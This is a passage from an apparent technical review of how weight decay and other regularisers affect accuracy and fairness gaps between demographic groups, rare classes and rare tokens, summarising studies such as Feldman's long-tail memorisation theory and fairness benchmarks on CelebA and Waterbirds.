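On average, the gap varied by 1.7 points across optimisers, 0.9 across model sizes and 0.4 with weight decay. Part of the difference is due to the number of options. Even if the results were only noise, the range of four results would be about 1.8 times the difference between two. After allowing for this, model size mattered about as little as weight decay, and the optimiser mattered about twice as much.

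No optimiser gave the smallest accuracy gap on every dataset. SGD did so on CelebA, AdamW on FairFace and both skin-disease datasets, and Adagrad on Waterbirds. The optimiser also changes the effect of a given weight decay, since Adam rescales an L2 penalty and AdamW does not, so a developer can't tune the optimiser and weight decay entirely separately.

Larger networks helped with the shortcut in Waterbirds, where moving from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 cut the equalised-odds gap from 33.5 to 19.5 points, although the accuracy gap rose slightly. On the datasets of people, model size had no consistent effect. The benchmark also included older vision-language models, which classified the images without training on these tasks. The average accuracy gap rose from 3.9 points for the smallest LLaVA-1.6 model to 7.3 for the largest, but fell from 10.5 to 3.2 for Gemma 3.

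RandAugment seems the best regulariser to try first. It raised average accuracy or AUC on all seven datasets and improved results for the worse-off group on six. It narrowed the accuracy gap between groups on only two, because the better-off group often gained more. Tan and colleagues describe it as improving parity, but their figures show that it tends to help both groups while leaving the gap much the same.

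Methods designed for fairness could change the gaps much more than tuning weight decay, but usually with some loss of accuracy. On CelebA, a penalty called GapReg cut the equalised-odds gap from 18.1 to 6.1 points and lowered accuracy by about one point. Group DRO narrowed the accuracy gap on five datasets, but accuracy for the worse-off group fell on three of them. Retraining the last layer on balanced data cut the equalised-odds gap on Waterbirds from 33.5 to 2.2 points and raised accuracy by 4 points. The same retraining made almost no difference on CelebA and UTKFace, which fits the warning by Tan and colleagues that datasets like Waterbirds may be too simple.

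### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers compared. Perrone and colleagues measured how much the gap varied over a whole random search, including configurations that no developer would use. Tan and colleagues compared classifiers they had already tuned for high accuracy on both groups. A penalty strong enough to make a classifier predict the same outcome for everyone has a large effect on the importance scores, but tuning for accuracy would rule it out.

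The penalties also covered very different ranges. The linear classifier's penalty went up to 1,000 and the benchmark's weight decay only to 0.01, though the same value can shrink different models by different amounts. The 2019 study found that L2 penalties of 0.1 and 1.0 lowered worst-group accuracy under ordinary training, but these are also above the benchmark's range.

The benchmark's L1 results suggest what stronger regularisation would have done. On Waterbirds, accuracy with the L1 penalty was 77.5%, close to the 77.8% a classifier would get by always answering "landbird". The equalised-odds gap fell from 30.9 points without a penalty to 11.2, and the demographic-parity gap fell from 23.5 to 8.3. On Fitz17k, the penalty lowered AUC from 89.7% to 82.3% and narrowed the demographic-parity gap from 5.6 to 2.1 points, but widened the AUC gap from 2.9 to 4.7. So a penalty that worsens an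 image classifier's overall performance can improve its demographic parity, much as in the linear example.

The choice of fairness measure is only part of the explanation, because tuned L2 decay had no consistent effect on demographic parity in the benchmark either. It narrowed the demographic parity gap on four datasets and widened it on three. The largest change was an increase of 1.6 points on HAM10000, where results varied by nearly 5 points between runs.

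A penalty may also reduce a classifier's reliance on sex more easily in tabular data than in photographs. In Adult, sex is a single column whose weight a penalty can shrink directly. In a photograph, information about gender is spread over many pixels and network features, and some of those features may also be needed to recognise wavy hair. Even in tables the advantage is limited, because other columns, such as family relationship with its values "husband" and "wife", reveal a person's sex. An L2 penalty tends to spread weight over correlated features rather than remove it from all of them.

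Finally, there may have been little overfitting for weight decay to prevent in the benchmark. Its networks started from pretrained weights, and training stopped once validation results had not improved for ten passes. The comparison of weight decays doesn't report training errors, so we can't tell how much overfitting remained. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about networks that start from random weights and train until they fit every example. A better experiment on those networks would vary only the weight decay and record training and test errors separately for each group.

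A developer has little reason to expect ordinary amounts of weight decay to narrow a group gap in a pretrained image classifier that already uses early stopping. A strong enough penalty will narrow the demographic-parity gap in a linear classifier or XGBoost, but this may be levelling down, so the developer needs to check how many people in each group still get a correct positive prediction.

### Weight decay and rare classes

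Weight decay has worked much better for rare classes. In *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing*, Alshammari, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. With weight decay at 0.0002, the typical setting in earlier methods, an ordinary network had an accuracy of 38.3%. Tuning the weight decay alone raised this to 46.1%, which beat several methods designed for imbalanced classes. These figures are averages over classes, so the rarest class counts as much as the most common one.

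They trace the problem to the last layer, which has a weight vector θ_k for each class k. The score for a class is the dot product of this vector with the image's features, so it depends on both the vector's direction and its length. Common classes tend to have longer vectors because more examples push them outwards. Suppose an image's features have length 1 and lie at 30 degrees to a rare class's vector and 60 degrees to a common class's vector. If the rare class's vector has length 1 and the common class's has length 2, the scores are 0.87 and 1.00, so the classifier picks the common class even though the features are closer in direction to the rare class's vector. If both vectors had length 1, the scores would be 0.87 and 0.50.

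Weight decay takes the same fraction off every vector, so a single shrinking step does not change their relative lengths. But it takes a larger amount off a long vector, and the training examples have to push harder to maintain that length. Over many steps, the lengths become more equal. Alshammari and colleagues found the same kind of balancing in hidden layers. They also tried a firmer limit, called MaxNorm, which after each step applies

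θ_k ← min(1, δ/‖θ_k‖) · θ_k

MaxNorm shortens any weight vector longer than δ and leaves the others alone. Forcing every vector to have the same length worked less well. The full method, which reached 53.4%, first trains the network with tuned weight decay. It then retrains the last layer with both weight decay and MaxNorm, using a loss that gives rare classes more weight.

Other regularisers help rare classes too. In *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) matched specialised methods by tuning batch size, data augmentation, the optimiser and label smoothing, which trains a network to be slightly less than fully confident in each label. On imbalanced versions of CIFAR-100, augmentation improved accuracy far more for rare classes than for common ones. Smaller batches helped when the imbalance was severe, but batch size hardly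 mattered when the classes were balanced.

They also provide clearer evidence of overfitting than most work on groups. With balanced classes, larger ResNets were always more accurate on the classes that would otherwise be rare. When the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, accuracy on the rare classes peaked at about 20 million parameters and then fell. Pretraining helped more with imbalanced data than with balanced data, which fits the suggestion that it reduced how much weight decay could help in the benchmark of Tan and colleagues.

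The same methods will not necessarily close gaps between groups of people. Each class is one of the classifier's possible answers and has its own weight vector in the last layer. In CelebA, the network uses the same vector to score "blond" for men and women, so making the class vectors more equal in length has no direct effect on the gap between the two groups.

Raising the true positive rate for a rare class can widen the gap between groups within it. Suppose "blond" is the rare class, and the scores of blond people follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 1 for women and 0 for men. If the network predicts "blond" only above a score of 1.5, the true positive rate is 31% for women and 7% for men. If better balance between the classes lowers that threshold to 0.5, the rates rise to 69% and 31%. More blond people of both sexes are then labelled correctly, but the equal-opportunity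 gap grows from 24 points to 38.

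## When does stronger regularisation widen the gap between groups?

Stronger regularisation can widen the demographic-parity gap when it stops a classifier from predicting a rare outcome for one group while the classifier still predicts it for the other. A penalty strong enough to make the classifier give everyone the same answer closes the gap. More generally, regularisation harms a small group when it removes not only noise but also patterns the classifier needs to make accurate predictions for that group.

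### Underestimation in underfitted models

Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning*, measure this effect with an underestimation score for each group a:

P(h(X) = 1 | A = a) / P(Y = 1 | A = a)

A score below 1 means the classifier makes fewer positive predictions for the group than the group has actual positives. The score doesn't depend on whether the predictions are right, so a score of 1 does not imply accuracy. But a low score does limit the true positive rate. At a score of 0.55, a classifier can find at most 55% of the group's positives.

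Cunningham and Delany trained two gradient boosting models on the Adult census data, one with 50 trees and the other with only 5, so the second underfitted. Their accuracies were 86% and 85%. Both models predicted too few high incomes, especially for women, and the shortfall was larger in the smaller model. In the data, 11% of women earn over $50,000, but the smaller model predicted this for only 6%, about 0.55 times the actual rate.

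They found a similar pattern in data on reoffending, using decision trees with 30 and 1,349 leaves. The smaller tree was more accurate on new cases but underestimated reoffending more, particularly among white defendants, who had the lower actual rate. Here a positive prediction is bad for the person who receives it, so the underestimation favoured white defendants. The score shows the direction of a model's errors, but whom those errors hurt depends on the application.

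They then varied the L2 penalty on a neural network, using two small datasets to which they added an artificial minority group. When the minority made up 30% of both the positive and the negative class, a strong penalty lowered its score about as much as the overall score. When it made up only 15% of the positive class, its score fell further. The training sets had only roughly five and ten positive minority examples, so the exact size of the effect means little.

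A later and larger experiment, in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning* (Blanzeisky and Cunningham, 2021), used 5,000 artificial university applicants, half of them from a disadvantaged group with lower average test scores and fewer admissions. The researchers varied the regularisation of a decision tree, gradient boosting, a neural network and logistic regression, and took the median of 20 repetitions. All four models underestimated the disadvantaged group's admissions more as regularisation grew stronger.

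A worked example shows why. Suppose that 10 of 100 women have a 60% chance of a high income, and that the chances of the other 90 are so low that 11 women in total have one. Among 100 men, 30 have an 80% chance, and 30 in total have a high income. The classifier predicts "high" above 50%. A penalty now pulls everyone's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), part of the way towards those of the population average, 24%:

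| Pull towards the average | Estimate for the 10 women | Estimate for the 30 men | Score, women | Score, men | True positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 80% | 0.91 | 1.00 | 25 points |
| 30% | 48% | 65% | 0 | 1.00 | 80 points |
| 60% | 37% | 47% | 0 | 0 | 0 points |

The moderate penalty widens the equal-opportunity gap from 25 to 80 points, and the strong one closes it by levelling down. The women lose their positive predictions first because their estimates were only just above the threshold.

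The first row also shows that a score below 1 does not prove underfitting, because its estimates are exactly right and the women's score is still 0.91. If every woman had the same 11% chance of a high income, the most accurate classifier would predict no high incomes among them and score 0. Blanzeisky and Cunningham found that underestimation grew when they added noise to the applicants' test scores. They attribute this to noisy data needing simpler models, but the threshold alone would produce some of it.

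### Rare features in a shared model

Another cause, besides the threshold, is that a penalty can shrink the weights of features that matter to a small group more than those of features that matter to a large one. This can happen in ridge regression when both groups share a model. If the features are uncorrelated, a penalty of strength λ again leaves each feature with a fraction s/(s + λ) of its weight, but s is now the feature's mean square over the whole population. Suppose a feature equals 1 or −1 when it is active and 0 otherwise, so that s is the share of people for whom it is active. At λ = 0.05, a feature active for 95% of people keeps 95% of its weight, while one active for 5% keeps only half.

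Now let a large group supply 4,750 training examples and a small group 250. Each group has 50 features of its own, which are inactive for the other group. As in the earlier example with separate models, the true weights in each group have a squared norm of 1 and the noise has variance 1. The expected excess error on a group with n examples is

(λ² + 50s²/n) / (s + λ)²

| λ | Large group | Small group | Gap |
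|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 0.200 | 0.189 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.167 | 0.156 |
| 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.300 | 0.288 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.467 | 0.449 |
| 10 | 0.834 | 0.990 | 0.156 |

With separate models, the gap shrank steadily as the penalty rose, but with the shared model it first narrows and then more than doubles. A separate model averages its loss over the group's own members, so s is 1 for both groups and the same λ shrinks their weights by the same proportion. The shared model averages its loss over everyone. The small group's features contribute to only 5% of that average, but their weights are penalised in full, so the effective penalty is λ/s, which is 19 times stronger than the large group's.

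A penalty of λ = 0.01 gives both groups their lowest error, so a developer who tunes for average error would also find the best setting for the small group. The groups share this optimum because they have equally strong signals and equal noise. However, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.05 adds 0.002 to the large group's error and 0.133 to the small group's. At λ = 10 the gap returns to 0.156, but only because the predictions are nearly useless for both groups.

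Rescaling the features would again make the shrinkage equal, but this works better for tabular data than for neural networks, which learn their own internal features during training.

### Shortcut features under a ridge penalty

Shortcut features turn out to be a case of the same rule. Let the core feature and the shortcut each equal 1 or −1, let them agree for 95% of people, and let the outcome equal the core feature. Half the sum of the two features is active only when they agree, and half their difference only when they disagree. In effect, the second is a rare feature that the model needs for the minority. A penalty shrinks it most, and the model does this by moving weight from the core feature to the shortcut:

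| λ | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Shortcut ÷ core | Squared error, majority | Squared error, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.98 |

These figures assume unlimited data, so the penalty does harm without preventing any overfitting. The core weight stays larger than the shortcut weight throughout, so a classifier using the sign of the output would still make no mistakes. Its margin on the minority would be much smaller, though, so noise in other features could change the prediction.

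*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, by Bombari and Mondelli, proves a general version. They measure a model's reliance on the shortcut by replacing each example's core feature with an unrelated one and checking how strongly the output still varies with the original label. In linear regression with more examples than features, this reliance averages zero without a penalty, rises as λ grows and eventually falls back towards zero. When there are enough examples per feature, and under some conditions on the core features, the λ that minimises ordinary test loss lies in the range where reliance is still rising. A developer who tunes the penalty for average performance therefore gets a model that relies partly on the shortcut.

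A very strong penalty eventually lowers the measure because it shrinks the whole output, so the fall is less reassuring than it seems. In the table, the shortcut weight is small at λ = 10, but it is larger relative to the core weight than at any lower λ, and a classifier's decisions depend on the weights' relative size.

Large models can still rely on a shortcut when the penalty is turned off. Bombari and Mondelli prove that a very wide model built on random nonlinear features behaves like linear regression with a positive penalty, even when its own penalty is zero. The size of this built-in penalty depends on the nonlinear function. In their experiments, two-layer networks trained on coloured digits and on pictures of boats and trucks still relied considerably on the shortcut with almost no regularisation.

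### Shared models compared with separate ones

Ridge theory can also predict the opposite effect. Subramonian and colleagues measured bias amplification as the gap in squared error between groups under one shared model, divided by the gap when each group has its own model. They varied the penalty in a setting with two groups of equal size and three features for every four training examples.

In overparameterised models, the ratio was generally above 1, and a stronger penalty lowered it towards 1. In models with fewer parameters than examples, the ratio was generally below 1, so sharing a model helped, but a stronger penalty reduced that advantage by raising the ratio towards 1. Near the interpolation threshold, the ratio was below 1 at intermediate penalties and above 1 at weak ones. The paper concludes that there may be a best penalty, or a best time to stop training, for avoiding amplification.

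The groups can have different errors even when the ratio is 1. Under an infinite penalty, shared and separate models both predict zero for everyone, so each group's error equals the strength of its signal. With the true weights that Subramonian and colleagues use, and feature variances of 0.5 and 1, the errors are 1 and 3. The gap is therefore 2 for both kinds of model, and the ratio is exactly 1. Their result shows when a penalty stops a shared model from adding to the gap, which helps in choosing between shared and separate models, but it does not show that the gap itself will shrink.

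### Classes that lose accuracy as the average rises

Image classifiers show a similar conflict, but between average accuracy and accuracy on individual classes of object rather than on groups of people. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), trained many networks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, varying one regulariser at a time. Their main example is random cropping, which trains the network on a random part of each image. Allowing crops as small as 8% of the image raised average accuracy, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

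Average accuracy was 77.1% with this standard setting and 77.3% with the best single setting. If each class had used its own best setting, the average would have been 79.4%. Some of that two-point difference must come from picking the highest of several noisy results for each class.

Weight decay also affected classes differently. For each class, the researchers tested the hypothesis that the regulariser raises accuracy, and counted the classes for which they could reject it:

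| Network and regulariser | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, random crops | 5.9% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| ResNet50, weight decay | 39.4% | 30.3% | 15.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, random crops | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, weight decay | 85.5% | 78.8% | 63.9% |

If weight decay made no difference to any class, the test would still reject the hypothesis for about 5% of classes at 95% confidence. The 30% for ResNet50 is far above that. The 79% for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, suggests instead that the weight decay was a poor choice for the whole network. The test also doesn't measure how much accuracy each class lost.

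*Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) made 25 comparisons between a training run with random crops and one without. On average, the crops lowered accuracy on 12.3% of ImageNet classes. Many of those drops were probably due to chance, but some classes lost accuracy in almost every comparison. "Cassette player" lost accuracy in all 25, by an average of 22 points.

Balestriero and colleagues argue that cropping harms some classes because it can remove what makes the object recognisable. Some kinds of object remain recognisable in 8% of the image, while others start to lose their identity at about half, so the network trains on some pictures that no longer show the labelled object. The researchers tried cropping only the classes that benefit, but the other classes lost accuracy just as fast as before.

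Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, explained why augmentation lowers accuracy on some classes and found that much of the measured harm was not real. Many ImageNet pictures fit more than one label, so a network can lose accuracy by switching from one defensible label to another. On the original labels, strong cropping lowered accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes by 5 percentage points. The drop was only 1 point when the researchers accepted any label that human annotators judged correct. Accuracy on the "barn spider" class was highest under the strongest cropping.

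With the corrected labels, 37 classes still lost more than 4 points, compared with 83 on the original labels. These losses often came from cropping images of other classes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, so the network learns to label wheels as cars. The developer therefore has to change the cropping for car images rather than wheel images. Making this kind of change for the wrongly predicted classes raised accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) also reports a training method that reduced the differences between classes, with results on five datasets.

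Kirichenko and colleagues studied augmentation, not weight decay, so their results don't show how much of the weight-decay result would remain with better labels. Weight decay could still make a network switch from one plausible label to another, even though it doesn't make a car look like a wheel, as augmentation can.

### Rare words in language models

Language models offer another test, because predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) is classification with tens of thousands of very unequal classes. Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024), in *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, trained models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews, using AdamW with different weight decays. They compared the average training loss, which common tokens dominate, with a balanced loss that counts every distinct token equally:

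| Weight decay | Average loss | Balanced loss | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 98.80% |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 | 98.78% |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 98.76% |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 | 98.71% |

Raising weight decay from 0 to 1.0 increased the average loss by a third and multiplied the balanced loss by about 2.5. Someone watching only the average could easily miss the larger rise in balanced loss. The rare-feature rule predicts this pattern, since weights used for rare tokens get few updates to counteract the shrinkage.

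These are training losses, however, and accuracy hardly changed. The models became less confident about rare tokens they had already seen, which need not make them worse at predicting rare tokens in new text. Alshammari and colleagues measured test accuracy on rare image classes and found that tuned weight decay helped. A penalty that worsens the fit to rare training examples may still improve predictions on new ones, so both results can be right. Pinto and colleagues suggest that neglecting rare tokens favours the language of majority groups, but they did not compare groups of speakers.

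Settings other than weight decay can also disadvantage rare tokens. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) traces part of the problem to the running average of squared gradients in optimisers such as Adam. In a small language model, when this average mostly reflected recent steps (β₂ = 0.95), the typical rare token received about 7% of its proper probability under Adam and 11% under AdamW. When the average covered a much longer period (β₂ = 0.999), any bias was too small to detect. Turning off weight decay may therefore not be enough to remove the disadvantage, though this does not undermine the comparison by Pinto and colleagues, who changed the weight decay and kept the same optimiser.

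### Why rare groups may need memorisation

So far the penalty has done harm by weakening patterns that several people share. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that regularisation can also harm rare groups by preventing the memorisation of single examples. The argument has four steps:

1. A class such as "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations, which differ in species, angle or lighting, and most of them are rare.
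2. A model often cannot classify a subpopulation correctly until it has seen an example from it.
3. In a training set of n examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once. Some have a frequency of around 1/n, so learning the label of that one example will help with new cases. Others are so rare that it will almost never matter.
4. A single example does not reveal which kind of subpopulation it came from, so a model that wants the useful ones has to memorise the useless ones too.

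Feldman turns this into a lower bound on test error. For every one-off example that the model fails to fit, the expected error rises above the best achievable level by at least

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. This ratio is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once. Suppose half of the one-off examples come from subpopulations with frequency 1/n and half from ones a hundred times rarer. Then τ is about 0.5/n, so memorising is worthwhile on average even though half of it is wasted. With 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, in which the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on, τ is about 0.47/n. About 17% of the examples are one-offs, and failing to fit them adds about 7 points to an unavoidable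 error of 15%.

The cost differs between groups. Feldman limits every example's memorisation score to 0.5 in a task with 10 classes and no wrong labels:

| Group | Training examples | Subpopulations | Lowest possible error | Added error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50,000 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| Small | 10,000 | 5,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| Large but varied | 50,000 | 25,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

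The minimum accuracy loss from limiting memorisation is more than twice as large for the small group as for the large one, and almost as large for a varied group as for a small one. If the actual losses equal these minimums, the accuracy gap between the large and small groups grows from 9.5 points to 11.5. Most of this gap exists even with ideal memorisation, because the small group's training data contain no examples from some of its subpopulations.

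Feldman's result seems to contradict the experiments in which memorising the exceptions to a shortcut harmed the minority, but in those experiments memorising kept the model from learning a core feature that worked for everyone. In Feldman's calculation, each subpopulation's label is independent of the others, so there is no general rule to learn, and a model that does not memorise can only guess. Real groups will usually lie somewhere between these two cases.

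### Testing the long-tail theory

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for training examples that a network memorises and that help it classify particular test images. They trained 4,000 networks on random 70% samples of CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on samples of ImageNet. They used these networks to calculate a memorisation score for each training image and estimate how much that image helped with each test image.

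About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for the same number of random images. The memorised images therefore contributed somewhat more to accuracy than random ones, even though some were outliers or mislabelled.

A closer test used 1,015 pairs of images from CIFAR-100, each made up of a memorised training image and a test image that it clearly helped the network to classify. The pairs involved 888 test images, and for 774 of these, only one training image had such an effect. Removing the training images in these pairs cut accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.1% to 45.4%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points, and the 888 images accounted for 2.4 of those points. The removed images therefore did little to help the network classify other test images, as the theory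 predicts.

The image pairs with the strongest influences were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which exaggerates how much memorisation would help with new images. More than 80% of the influences were weaker, and those pairs usually looked alike without coming from the same series. Removing an image from the training set is also more drastic than regularising, because the network loses everything it could have learned from the image, not just its memorised label.

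Feldman and Zhang conclude that techniques limiting memorisation will hurt under-represented subpopulations most. This is a prediction from their theory, since they did not compare groups of people or vary a regularisation penalty. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extended their tests to language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts such work as support for the theory, but warns that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can combine rare features it has memorised to handle new combinations of them.

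In a side experiment, Feldman and Zhang trained only a new final layer on a network's fixed representation. Just 38 CIFAR-100 images then had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. Most of the memorisation had happened in the earlier layers, so regularising only the last layer during retraining would leave it in place, whether it helps or hurts.

### Private training

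Differentially private training limits memorisation by design, which makes it a useful test of the prediction. It guarantees that changing one person's record can have only a small effect on the trained model. In the weak form that Feldman analyses, changing one training label can raise the probability of any given prediction from p to at most

e^ε · p + δ

where smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy. Suppose there are 10 classes and the rest of the data give no clue to an example's label. With δ close to zero, a private model can then fit that label with a probability of at most 27% when ε = 1, and 60% when ε = 1.8. The second case has the same cost as limiting memorisation scores to 0.5, so the table of group costs applies to it directly.

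Feldman cites results from 2017 in which private training reduced average accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. He also cites *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, a 2019 paper by Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, which found that less frequent subgroups lost more accuracy. Hooker and colleagues later found similarly unequal losses from compressing networks, which, like private training, restricts what they can memorise. In both cases, error rose most on atypical examples.

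This pattern fits the long-tail theory, but it could have causes other than memorisation. The usual private training method caps each example's influence on every update and then adds random noise. Both steps can also slow the learning of patterns that a small group shares, much as a ridge penalty shrinks the weights on rare features.

The theory also implies that the unequal loss of accuracy can sometimes be avoided. Memorisation matters only when the right label cannot be predicted from the other training examples, so collecting more data from the small group should help. In Feldman's calculation, raising that group's sample from 10,000 to 50,000 cuts the minimum loss from 3.5 points to 1.5. Features learned from public data could also help if they make rare examples easier to predict.

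Feldman suggests regularising the groups by different amounts, or giving them different levels of privacy. Weaker privacy for a small group would let the model memorise more of the group's examples and recover some accuracy. But membership inference attacks already tend to reveal more about small groups, so the people who gained accuracy would also have the records that are easiest to expose.

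## How should the strength of regularisation be chosen and its effect on groups measured?

Suppose a developer trains the same classifier with many penalty strengths and must keep one. Let E_g(λ) be the validation error on group g with penalty λ, and p_g the group's share of the validation data. Three common rules are:

- lowest average error: minimise Σ_g p_g E_g(λ)
- lowest worst-group error: minimise max_g E_g(λ)
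- a limit on the gap: minimise average error among the penalties for which the group gap is at most ε

These rules can lead to very different penalties. In the ridge example with separate models, average error is lowest at λ = 0.019, while the small group's error is lowest at λ = 0.2. Keeping the gap between the groups to 0.05 requires a λ of about 0.95, at which both groups have higher error than with no penalty. In the CelebA experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO similarly gave higher average accuracy with the standard penalty but higher worst-group accuracy with the strong one.

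### How much the selection rule matters

Idrissi and colleagues measured what happens when a developer has no group labels for the validation data and so chooses settings by average accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, averaged over their four datasets:

| Method | Chosen by worst-group accuracy | Chosen by average accuracy | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 57.9% | 15.6 points |
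| Reweighted groups | 78.4% | 61.2% | 17.2 points |
| Balanced subset | 78.8% | 68.4% | 10.4 points |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 65.6% | 14.9 points |

The rule for selecting a model mattered more than the training method. An ordinary classifier chosen by worst-group accuracy did better on the worst group than a group DRO model chosen by average accuracy. The best weight decay for ordinary training was 0.0001 on both text datasets, 0.001 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The learning rate, batch size and stopping time varied too, so these results do not show the effect of weight decay alone.

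In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train an ordinary classifier briefly, then train a second one with extra weight on the examples that the first got wrong. When they tuned this method for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Tuning for average accuracy also typically led to a weaker L2 penalty and more passes through the data.

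On CelebA, a 40-point gain in accuracy for blond men raises average test accuracy by only 0.36 points, so a loss of about 0.4 points among everyone else cancels the increase.

The selection rule made less difference in the benchmark by Tan and colleagues, where the two groups were larger. They chose the ordinary classifier both by highest overall accuracy or AUC and by their usual rule, which considers both groups' results. The usual rule gave a smaller gap on five of the seven datasets and made no difference on the other two. The largest change was on HAM10000, from 5.3 to 4.1 points. On average the gap was 0.33 points smaller, about twice the change from tuned weight decay in the same benchmark.

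A rule based only on the gap between groups has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out accuracy. *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (2023) varied the penalty in ensembles trained for privacy. A stronger penalty reduced the difference between groups in the extra loss from private training, but it also reduced accuracy. A developer who minimised only that difference would keep raising the penalty even as accuracy fell.

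One safeguard is to require a minimum accuracy. *Re-weighting Based Group Fairness Regularization via Classwise Robust Optimization* (2023) selects the fairest model that has at least 95% of the ordinary classifier's accuracy. On CelebA, an ordinary classifier with 95.8% accuracy would set the minimum at 91.0%, which rules out a classifier that always answers "not blond", since its accuracy is 86.7%. This safeguard can fail when positives are rare. If only 3% of people are truly positive and the ordinary classifier is 98% accurate, the minimum is 93.1%, and a classifier that always answers "no" passes with 97% accuracy and no equal-opportunity gap.

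### Tuning without group labels

Developers often lack group labels even for their validation data. In that case, *Change is Hard* (2023) uses worst-class accuracy instead, which needs only the true class labels. This would help little on CelebA, because women make up 93% of the blond people in the test set, so accuracy on the blond class mostly reflects accuracy on women.

Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2023), in *Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access*, build stand-in groups from a classifier's mistakes. Their method, Antigone, has four steps:

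1. Train ordinary classifiers with many different settings.
2. For each classifier, split the validation examples into those it gets right, which stand in for the better-off group, and those it gets wrong, which stand in for the worse-off group.
3. Calculate the mean image of each set, and keep the classifier whose two mean images are furthest apart.
4. Use that classifier's two sets in place of the true groups when tuning the final model.

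The third step rests on a short calculation. Let α be the share of the "better-off" set that really belongs to the worse-off group, and β the share of the "worse-off" set that really belongs to the better-off group. If these mix-ups are random, then for demographic parity and equal opportunity

measured gap = (1 − α − β) × true gap

The distance between the mean images shrinks by the same factor, so the largest distance indicates the most accurate stand-in groups. In one CelebA example, men made up 4% of the blond people the classifier labelled correctly and 65% of those it labelled incorrectly. That gives α = 0.04, β = 0.35 and a factor of 0.61, so a true equal-opportunity gap of 30 points would be measured as 18. The factor is the same for every candidate model, so it does not change their ranking.

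The mix-ups are not really random, as Veldanda and colleagues acknowledge. The "worse-off" set contains people whom an ordinary classifier misclassified, and a similar model will tend to misclassify them too, whatever their gender. The tuning results show how much this matters. They used the stand-in groups and then the true groups to tune Just Train Twice on CelebA, keeping average validation accuracy within a fixed band each time:

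| Average accuracy | Equal-opportunity gap, stand-in groups | Equal-opportunity gap, true groups | Worst-group accuracy, stand-in groups | Worst-group accuracy, true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94–95% | 30.1 points | 30.4 points | 59.0% | 62.1% |
| 93–94% | 26.4 points | 22.7 points | 62.6% | 67.9% |
| 92–93% | 20.2 points | 16.9 points | 68.1% | 72.5% |
| 91–92% | 16.3 points | 10.1 points | 63.2% | 77.3% |
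| 90–91% | 13.1 points | 6.8 points | 63.1% | 78.6% |

An ordinary classifier had a gap of 46.4 points and a worst-group accuracy of 38.7%. The best result with stand-in groups achieved about three quarters of the improvement in worst-group accuracy that true labels made possible. The two versions' results differed more when the developer was willing to give up more average accuracy. For demographic parity, the results stayed within 0.1 points of each other in every band.

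Stand-in groups gave results closer to those from the true groups with a method that retrains only the last layer. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 81% with stand-in groups and 82% with true groups, and on Waterbirds it was 82% and 84%. The method needs an ordinary classifier that fails mostly on one group. As the researchers made the groups in CelebA more equal in size, the classifier became fairer and the stand-in groups became less accurate. The researchers also tuned the penalty along with other settings of a fairness method, so it is unclear how well stand-in groups would work for choosing the weight decay of an ordinary classifier.

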